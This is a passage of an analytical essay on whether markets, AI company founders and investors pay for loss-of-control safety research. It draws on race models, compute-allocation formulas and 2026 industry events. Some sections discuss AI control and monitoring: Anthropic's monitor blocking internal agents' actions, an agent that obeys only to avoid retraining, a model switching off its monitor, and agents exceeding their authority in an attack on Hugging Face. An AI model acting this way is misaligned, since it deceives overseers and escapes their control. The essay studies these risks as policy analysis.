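The companies had no papers on control in 2024, but Anthropic's later monitoring of its own AI agents supports the prediction about control. Soni reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitor screened each of their actions before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. According to Business Today, a separate system reviews the agents' records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

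Many of the blocked actions may have been ordinary mistakes. But Anthropic now relies on agents for much of its own research, so it needs the control techniques it develops. It would suffer directly if an agent deleted its data or sabotaged its code.

The prediction about power-seeking also looks reasonable. OpenAI expanded its work on agents that exceed their authority after the attack on Hugging Face, once the problem was no longer hypothetical.

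Publication counts are less encouraging. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a January blog post, compared companies by the share of their published research that concerned safety. Its most surprising finding was that Anthropic's share had fallen steadily, and it concludes that the company's reputation for safety comes mostly from around 2023. But the share may have fallen only because Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more. The post also counts every publication equally, so a short announcement has the same weight as a year's research.

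One reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised a more basic objection. Companies publish very little of their research on making their best models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of other science. Safety's share of its papers therefore looks low for reasons unrelated to how it divides its effort on frontier models. This objection seems right, which makes Anthropic's compute figures more informative than any count of papers, even though they cover only one week at one company.

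### Whether customers already pay

One objection to the claim that loss-of-control research has no market is that customers already pay for it when they buy AI agents. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants it to follow instructions, stay within its permissions and report its actions truthfully. Developers competing for these customers have to reduce the disobedience that loss-of-control researchers worry about.

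Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to The Indian Express. If even a small part of that revenue pays for work on making agents obey, customers may be funding more of the relevant research than all the charities in the field.

How far the objection holds depends on which methods serve both purposes. The table applies Delaney and colleagues' reasoning about usefulness to a business buying AI agents.

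| Method | What the business gets now | What it could do about a terminal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | An agent that understands requests and follows them | Teach a model what people want, as long as they can judge its work |
| Robustness | Fewer strange mistakes in unusual situations | Keep a model's behaviour stable in situations it has never met |
| Honesty | Fewer false statements | Reveal a hidden plan |
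| Control | Permission to use an agent it does not fully trust | Stop a model whose aims are bad |
| Interpretability | Little directly, though it may lead to better models | Show whether a model is deceiving its developer |
| Model organisms | Almost nothing | Show whether safety training removes deception |
| Safety by design | Perhaps a less capable product | Give strong reasons to trust a model before anyone uses it |

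The objection is strong for the first four rows. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a database could also stop one from copying itself to another computer, and the developer can charge for the first use. Research in the last three rows depends much more on a developer or donor who cares about preventing terminal failures for its own sake.

Even in the first four rows, customers pay for only part of what the method could do. A developer might sell either of two versions of an accounting agent. The first follows instructions because training gave it the aims its developer intended, while the second has different aims and follows instructions to avoid being retrained. Both do the accounts perfectly, so no customer would pay more for the first. Because customers pay for obedience they can observe, the developer has no commercial reason to find out which version it has sold.

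Customers also want some of the behaviour that makes agents dangerous. An agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use, so developers train agents to keep trying. That persistence contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer can teach an agent to persist only within its permissions, and customers would probably pay for that. They would be less keen on an agent that often stopped to ask whether to continue.

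Anthropic describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express, and warns that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A prospectus is supposed to cover everything that could go wrong, so this may be too pessimistic. But if customers were clearly paying for all of the safety research, Anthropic would have a strong reason to tell investors.

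Customers do pay indirectly for protection against loss of control, but mainly against the kinds they would notice. The indirect-payment objection therefore refutes the strong thesis but leaves the weak one mostly intact.

### What a safety start-up can sell

A start-up could try to sell safety separately from the model, most obviously to businesses that use agents. Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers together spent at least $2.9 billion in the year to September, including more than 1,900 that spent at least $1 million each. If they spent another 5 per cent of that total on outside monitoring, the market would be worth about $145 million a year from one developer's customers alone.

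Such a company has some advantages over a research charity. It can grow without waiting for grants, and it sees how agents from several developers fail in real use. It can also sell the same monitor to the customers of careless developers, which would help with the weakest-link problem.

But the start-up will tend to work on what its customers notice. Suppose it has one engineer to spare. She could reduce the monitor's false alarms, which annoy every customer in the first week, or test whether the monitor would catch a model that behaved well until it could switch the monitor off. The second project matters far more for preventing a terminal failure, but customers would see no difference in the product, and a competitor that chose the first would win their business.

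A start-up that worked only on terminal failures would have to sell to frontier developers. There are few of them, they can do the work themselves, and they decide how much access outsiders get to their models. Laws that require audits will bring evaluators some more business, but mostly checking compliance. Governments could also buy the research, but the start-up would then depend on public money, much as a university laboratory does.

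The case for safety start-ups is probably strongest in control, where businesses and frontier developers need similar tools. It is weakest in safety by design, which may take many years to produce anything a customer could use.

### What governments and charities add

Governments have funded some of the work that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues note that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. This is a large sum for a subject on which three leading companies had published two papers in two and a half years, but it is well below the rough estimate of what Anthropic spent on safety compute in half a year.

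The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops safety evaluations and runs them on leading companies' models. Companies already had reasons to work on evaluations, but Delaney and colleagues argue that the institute's work is still worth funding because companies and the evaluators they pay both have reasons to make tests too easy.

Charities can take on research that has no customer, but they have their own reasons to drop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was long a leading proponent of agent foundations, moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports work on how AI systems interact, which is also neglected. Its board has included senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some people at these companies evidently thought the subject mattered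 more than their employers' publications suggested.

Anthropic's success may give charities much more to spend. Its employees have pledged shares to charity, according to thezvi, and the company could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion when it goes public. A thousandth of that would be $2 billion, many times the size of the ARIA programme. Nobody knows how much of the pledged money will go to loss-of-control research. But the money would come from the sale of AI models, and donors could spend it on work that the models' buyers would not have paid for.

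### Where more safety compute would come from

Donors can pay for researchers, but some experiments require the compute that frontier developers use to train and run their best models. Gan studies who should give it up if a regulator makes a developer do more safety research. The developer in his economic model divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers:

research share + safety share + customer share = 1

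He starts with compute shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Extra compute for safety can be taken from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer to produce better models.

The model covers a period of very fast progress that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute it receives, so halving research's share of compute cuts the pace at any given moment to about 71 per cent of what it would have been. Because total compute is growing, the period ends only 4.1 months later.

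The danger at any moment is

(danger from operating the current model + danger from each new step × pace of research) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower research means more months spent operating each dangerous model, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before the next one arrives. At the 5 per cent share, S grows fast enough to halve the danger about every eight months, compared with what it would have been without that knowledge.

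More compute speeds up this learning, with diminishing returns. For a safety share s, the speed relative to the starting point is

ψ + (1 − ψ) × √(s / 5%)

Here ψ is the part of learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns by studying models already in use. Gan assumes that ψ is one half, so doubling the safety share raises the speed of learning by 21 per cent. If ψ were nine-tenths, doubling the share would add only 4 per cent. The indirect-payment objection is partly a claim that ψ is high, because selling agents teaches developers how to control them. For problems that do not appear in ordinary use, ψ could be very different from Gan's assumed value.

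The regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months. The table shows some of the best ways Gan found to use that allowance.

| Policy | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety compute | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
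| Customers give up more compute, but only early on | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Research gives up compute throughout* | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

*Best constant split if customers could never use more than 45 per cent of the compute.

Spending early is better because the knowledge protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less while models are weaker and compute is scarcer. A more finely adjusted version lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent.

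These percentages are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how quickly safety research works so that a 12-month pause would reduce that chance to 40 per cent. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the best customer-funded policy reduces it to about 14 per cent. The comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages themselves, but it also depends on safety research being productive.

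Whether the compute for loss-of-control research should come from customers or from capability research depends on what happens when the fast progress ends. If the compute that capability research no longer needs can go straight to customers, slowing that research makes them wait longer for it, and they lose less by giving up some service now. In the main case, the compute should come from customers if they would get more than 63.5 per cent of the compute afterwards. Otherwise, delay does them little harm, and it should come from capability research.

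Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers also depends on how much compute research already uses. The larger research's share, the less a small cut slows it down. Once that share exceeds about 64 per cent, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should take its extra safety compute from capability research. That conclusion is uncertain because the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, and research alone may take less than 64 per cent.

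Gan also considers a regulator that must choose fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. Not knowing this makes little difference unless safety work also makes models more capable. In that case, the regulator's policy can leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed policy would at the same service budget. The methods that are easiest to fund commercially are therefore also the hardest to regulate with a minimum share, because a developer could meet the minimum partly with work that speeds up its next model.

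In Gan's model, customers bear the burden by getting less service, but the model has no prices, so it does not show who would bear the cost in money. More importantly, the developer in the model has no aims of its own and follows the regulator's orders, whereas a real developer would have to give up the compute willingly. Gan infers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company already turns away paying customers to keep compute for research, which suggests that it values that compute more than the revenue it would bring in. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September commits them to monitoring their models, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

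## Founders' self-interest in avoiding catastrophe

### The reply at full strength

The people who run real AI companies want to stay alive, and a terminal failure would kill them and their families along with everyone else. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would do this. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the book's website, raises a question that readers are likely to ask: if building such a system is fatal, why would self-interest lead anyone to build it?

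The reply addresses all three premises of the market argument. A founder wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe whether or not customers complain. He cannot be certain how safe his company's models are, but he can read every internal test result and ask for more tests. His decisions can also change the risk noticeably, whereas each customer who switched to a safer developer in the earlier example changed it by one part in 100 billion. And because he controls the budget, he can spend company money to reduce the risk he fears.

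Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, credits Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a formal version of this reply. They model AI development as a two-player game and find that both players can stick to safe development without anybody forcing them if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

### What a founder would pay

Suppose a founder owns 1.4 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so his shares are worth $21 billion, and he values his own survival at the same amount. These numbers are illustrative, though the stake is realistic. If a research programme would lower the chance of a fatal catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction is worth $21 million to him. Since only 1.4 cents of each dollar the company spends comes out of his own wealth, he would approve a budget of up to about $1.5 billion.

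The same programme would be worth about $8 trillion to humanity if each of eight billion lives were worth $1 million, a tenth of what American agencies assume. The founder would therefore stop spending at less than a five-thousandth of that value.

His company may also not be the one that matters. If it builds the decisive system only a quarter of the time, and the research protects only its own models, his limit falls to about $375 million. In general,

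most he would approve = Δ × q × L / σ

where Δ is the reduction in risk if his company builds the decisive system, q is the chance that it does, L is the value he puts on surviving, and σ is his share of the company.

If a founder values his survival at exactly what his shares are worth, L/σ equals the value of the whole company, whatever the size of his stake. The limit would be the same for a founder with a tenth of the shares or for seven founders deciding together. It rises only if a founder values his life at more than his shares. If he valued it at $210 billion, he would approve spending up to $15 billion, which is still about a five-hundredth of the value to humanity.

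These limits are of the same order of magnitude as actual spending. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic spends $540 million to $780 million a year on safety compute. If that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a founder with a limit of $1.5 billion would want to spend more, and one with a limit of $375 million would think the company was already spending too much. Nobody knows how much the spending reduces the risk, but fear of death could plausibly justify a budget of this size. That is enough to refute the strong thesis that nobody has a private reason to pay.

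Anthropic's founders fit the example well. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven held about 240 million shares before the company went public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held 240.6 million, or 3.6 per cent of one class of stock. Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* puts the company's total at about 16.9 billion shares, including options and convertible securities, so his stake in the whole company was 1.4 per cent. That stake would be worth $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*.

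Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17 a share, according to The Paypers. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering. Amodei's remaining 237 million shares, 1.3 per cent of the company, were worth about $23 billion at the closing price. The founders control most shareholder votes through a jointly held company.

All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, although Free Press Journal notes that the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who plans to keep a fifth of his shares loses only 0.28 cents of his own money for each dollar the company spends. If he still values his life at $21 billion, his limit on company spending rises from $1.5 billion to $7.5 billion. But the pledge makes less difference if he cares about what the charities would do with the money.

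### Private gains and shared losses

A founder who would pay for safety research might still refuse to cancel a dangerous model. Katja Grace explains why in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). In one of her examples, someone must either deploy the largest model yet or cancel the project. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career, which cancelling would badly damage. A 1 per cent risk to humanity therefore matters less to him than a tenth of his career, so he deploys the model.

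A founder keeps the career while everyone shares the risk, so he takes more risk than is good for humanity, even though he would hate to see it die out. Grace adds that he has even less reason to stop if he expects somebody else to deploy a similar model anyway. Elon Musk has described similar reasoning. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he said in 2025 that he had held back on AI until he realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he preferred taking part to watching.

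Money is probably not founders' main motive. Someone with $21 billion has little use for another $21 billion and would be foolish to risk his life for it. Fame, power and the wish to be the person who builds the technology may matter more.

Founders also disagree about the danger. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". What either man would pay for research also depends on how much he thinks it would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent and easy to halve would pay a lot more than someone who expects catastrophe but would pay nothing because he thinks research is hopeless.

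Founders are unlikely to be typical in their beliefs. If a hundred people could start an AI company and 95 refuse because they think it is too dangerous, the other five will run the industry. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that most heads of today's AI companies had seen the arguments that superhuman AI is lethal and convinced themselves that building it would be all right.

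The same page expresses doubt that executives who quote high probabilities of catastrophe really feel them. It notes that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below one in 100,000 over 50 years. It also lists inventors who harmed themselves, such as Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 when his engine exploded. Valier presumably wanted to live as much as any AI founder does. His death shows that wanting to live does not guarantee good judgement, but it is weak evidence of how often founders misjudge the danger.

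Some founders may hope that AI will lengthen their lives. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that building superhuman AI quickly could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. The post's author doubts that government officials think this way but suspects that heads of AI companies might.

This hope gives a founder more life to lose, so he should pay more for research that makes AI safer without delaying it. But it also gives him a reason to avoid delay, because he could die while waiting. Suppose a founder in his forties, such as Amodei (born in 1983, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025), has a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in any given year, and successful AI would remove that risk. A year's pause would then improve his own chances of survival only if it lowered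 the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Future generations would not face that risk of dying during the pause.

### A race between people who want to live

The calculation so far has treated rivals' behavior as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published as a journal article in 2016) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and respond to one another's choices. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

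A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind which team builds a safe AI, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than recklessness.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers s by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

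s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins. It chooses a safety level, s, equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is only slightly ahead takes few precautions. The table applies both results with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if every team knows all of them |
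|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 22% |

Every team in this model treats disaster as its worst outcome, so the model already accounts for founders' self-interest. That self-interest protects them well only when they don't much mind losing. An enmity of 1 seems far too high for a founder who mainly wants to survive, because he would live and probably stay rich if a rival built a safe AI. But even at an enmity of 0.1, five teams that know one another's capabilities have a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

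The model's main weakness is its assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. Real developers can't do this, because nobody knows how to guarantee safety, even by working slowly. The model also has only one round, so teams cannot learn from incidents, punish a rival that cuts corners or agree to slow down. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

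### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion by studying the moment of deployment. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI worth V. Deploying costs I, and there is a probability a that the AI is safe. If it is not, each player suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

leader's payoff = a × V − (1 − a) × D − I

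follower's payoff = −(1 − a) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/a. Without a rival, deploying would be worthwhile only if V exceeded (I + (1 − a) × D)/a. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players deploy there despite expecting a net loss.

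For example, suppose I is $100 billion, a is 80 per cent, and D is $10 trillion. Players race once the AI is worth more than $125 billion, although deploying it makes sense in its own right only above about $2.6 trillion. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the threshold for sensible deployment would rise to about $25 trillion, but players would still race at $125 billion. A founder's fear of catastrophe would then have no effect on when he deployed.

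The result depends on an assumption about the rival. Each player compares deploying now with watching the other deploy an equally risky AI now, and never with a world in which nobody deploys. Suppose instead that if one player holds back, the other goes ahead with probability g. Leading is then better only if

V > (I + (1 − g) × (1 − a) × D) / a

The threshold in the example triples to $375 billion when g is 90 per cent and rises to about $1.4 trillion when g is 50 per cent. The catastrophe cancels out completely only if a founder is certain that his own restraint would achieve nothing.

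Tan also models the players as risk-neutral states and gives the loser almost none of the prize. Those assumptions may fit a contest for military dominance, but the founder of a losing company could keep his life and much of his wealth. Tan finds that sharing the prize would help, though in the example the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of it to stop players deploying too early.

Fear of catastrophe can even make a founder race harder, if he thinks his company is more careful than its rivals. Suppose he gives his AI an 85 per cent chance of being safe and his rival's 80 per cent. Deploying first then lowers the expected cost of catastrophe by 5 per cent of $10 trillion, or $500 billion. This exceeds the $100 billion cost of deploying, so he would go first even if the AI were commercially worthless. Tan attributes such reasoning to Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who cannot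 all be right that their own company is the most careful.

### Whether fear could hold a truce together

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers the best theoretical defence of the founders' reply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a truce cannot last unless somebody enforces it. The post argues that the AI race is different if the players fear AI enough.

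If neither side builds superhuman AI, both get nothing. If one side builds it alone, there is a probability p that everyone loses D and otherwise the builder gains W. Neither side wants to break a truce as long as

p > W / (W + D)

If a founder thinks catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, a truce can hold once he puts the probability of catastrophe above 25 per cent, the top of Amodei's range. If he thinks it would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, the bottom of that range. At 99 times as bad, it falls to 1 per cent. A founder who expected AI to make him almost immortal might think winning nearly as good as catastrophe would be bad, and would then keep to a truce only if he thought catastrophe about as likely as not.

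Racing is also stable in this game, because if one side is going to build the AI anyway, the other does better by trying to get there first. The truce leaves both sides better off, but each needs confidence that the other is keeping it, and the post's author regards verification as the hard part. Tan argues that a truce of this kind is possible only before a race begins, because afterwards each player assumes that the other is already speeding up. A player may still be able to check whether its rival has slowed down, so Tan's claim is too strong, but it does explain why founders who agree about the danger can go on racing.

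### How much the prize outweighs the fear

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts more into speed. Below a critical number, the companies expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people, but above that number they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

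Dziuda explains in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the race. Dropping out would give up the chance of winning without making the company safer. More resources for each company always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but when there are few companies, they may also make it safer by letting each company work on both speed and safety. That safety gain depends on how real companies would divide the extra money, and they might well spend it on speed.

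*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the conflict between fear of catastrophe and ambition. It models three companies that each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research, during the same period of very fast progress as in Gan's work on safety compute. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. Each company therefore has about as much reason to avoid a catastrophe as a founder who values his life at the price of his shares.

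A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total danger by more than a certain hurdle:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ is the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner. With three companies, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. If one rule bound all three companies, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent, because the rule would reflect all of the danger and no company could get ahead by moving faster.

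| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed does not help them win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| They all follow the rule that suits them best as a group | 0.06% | 6% |

The third row supports the founders' reply better than anything else in these models. In that row, each company is selfish and counts only a third of the danger its research adds, yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. Self-interest would strongly restrain founders if they had nothing to gain by being first.

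Founders who value their lives above their shares would also race less. Gan does not model this, but the formula is easy to adapt. If each founder values his life as much as his expected share of the industry's future value, the prize makes up a quarter of what is at stake for him instead of half. For a prize of that size, Gan finds a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, down from 75 per cent but still far above the 6 per cent that a common rule would achieve.

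Gan largely assumes the race that produces these results. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed again comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend half their compute on research. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the race, so this version of the model cannot explain why founders who think the danger is small would race so fast. At 25 per cent the model can still produce the race, but removing the advantage of speed closes only 69 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the main case. The best common rule would also nearly halt capability research and stretch 18 months of progress to 69 months, which is hard to imagine any industry accepting.

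In the main version, safety research is fixed at 5 per cent of each company's compute. When Gan raises this share to 25 per cent for every company, they increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent. A founder who pays for more safety research out of fear of catastrophe may therefore lose part of the benefit, because the research makes companies less afraid to race.

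### What one careful founder can achieve

A founder who is more afraid than his rivals could slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect this to help if his commitment is credible, because competitors should then slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction expected if all three companies were held to the same limit.

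Slowing down unilaterally could also backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that slows development and moves compute into safety while a follower keeps racing. Considered alone, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 per cent. But the danger lasts until one country finishes, so the delay gives the follower more time to cause a catastrophe, and the total chance rises from 80 to 97 per cent. A founder who believed something like this would think it safer to keep going, which would also serve his own interests.

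### What founders did in 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei published a 38-page essay in January 2026 warning that superhuman AI posed a "real danger" of damage to civilisation. Quartz notes that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", and interprets the essay as partly an attempt to position his company.

A month later, Anthropic weakened its promise to act on such fears unilaterally. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

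The founders' desire to survive presumably did not change between January and February. Their new condition resembles the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. The condition would also make sense to a founder who thought a close rival would deploy a similar model anyway. But a company that cared only about revenue would have wanted the same change, so the new policy does not show which motive was stronger. It does show that the founders' interest in survival was not enough to keep an unconditional promise in place.

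In September Amodei asked for restraint that would apply to everyone. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

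Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, inviting in the evaluators. OpenAI promised to match it, and neither company gave up any speed by inviting them in. This fits the race models, in which frightened founders ask for a common limit but don't adopt one alone. Bueno de Mesquita warns in the UChicago Harris interview that such calls need not be public-spirited, since common rules relieve the pressure on companies to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. That hardly counts against Amodei's proposal, because a rule that founders want for selfish reasons could also protect everyone else.

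OpenAI's conduct fits the models less well. It paused some of its training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without any promise from its rivals to do the same. Tan predicts "warning shots", disasters that humanity survives, will not slow the race, yet OpenAI slowed after a much smaller incident. But the August pause lasted only two weeks, and the risk of lawsuits or a damaged reputation would also have given OpenAI reason to stop.

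Founders who want a common limit cannot impose it on one another, and governments have been slow to impose one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay appeared, but the accord set no limit on how fast either company could develop its models.

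## What investors demand and what they can price

### Why owners might insist on safety

Founders need investors' money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The investors' reply to the market argument is that people with this much money at stake will insist on safety, even if customers never ask for it and founders are tempted to race.

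The reply is most persuasive for diversified owners, such as pension funds that hold small stakes in thousands of companies. Suppose a fund has $300 million in AI developers and $9.7 billion in everything else. The developers could take a shortcut that would raise their value by 10 per cent but add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that halves the value of all other companies. The fund would gain $30 million on its AI shares and lose an average of $48.5 million on the rest, so it should oppose the shortcut, while an investor who owned only AI shares would welcome it.

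Diversified owners also have less reason to want a race. A fund that owns equal stakes in three developers gains nothing when one of them takes customers from another. In Gan's model of the race, catastrophe is far less likely if all three companies follow the rule that is best for them as a group, and a common owner would choose that rule. Such owners may soon be typical, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would hold the big AI companies more or less as an index.

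### Failures that a share price can reflect

Investors have good reason to pay for protection against failures that a company survives. Suppose a ban, scandal or lawsuit would take 30 per cent off the value of a $1.5 trillion developer. A safety programme that cut the probability of this loss by one percentage point would be worth $4.5 billion to shareholders. That is roughly six to eight times the earlier estimate of Anthropic's annual spending on safety compute.

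Investors reacted to such risks in 2026. WGCU reports that technology shares fell after the American midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. Altman postponed OpenAI's planned 2026 share listing after the attack on Hugging Face.

A developer bears only part of the harm from such a failure. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could bring public backlash and regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have an interest in OpenAI's safety, but only those who also own part of OpenAI have any standing to ask for it.

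Extinction is different because it affects all investments equally. The table shows what $100 invested in either a developer's shares or a government bond might be worth after a year.

| Outcome | Developer's shares | Government bond |
|---|---|---|
| The business does well | $150 | $105 |
| A ban, scandal or lawsuit | $40 | $105 |
| Extinction | $0 | $0 |

Let d be the chance of extinction, and b the chance of a ban, scandal or lawsuit if everyone survives. The average payments are:

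shares = (1 − d) × (150 − 110 × b)

bond = (1 − d) × 105

The shares pay more on average whenever b is below about 41 per cent. The factor 1 − d appears in both lines and cancels out, so the investor would make the same choice whether d was 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent.

Mowshowitz applies this to Anthropic. He considers its shares a much better buy than its bonds because the company may do extremely well, and adds that if it kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". In *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, Ro (2026) likewise advises investors not to sell solely because of existential risk. Investors who hold their shares keep their gains if there is no catastrophe, and losing money would not be their main problem if there were one. This is sensible advice for one investor, whose sale would not make anyone safer. But if every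 investor follows it, the share price gives a developer no reason to reduce the risk.

Concern for its share price may even discourage a developer from funding loss-of-control research. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research that makes extinction one percentage point less likely. Every share and bond in the world becomes more likely to pay out, including those of its rivals, but only this developer is $1 billion poorer. Its shares become less attractive compared with other investments.

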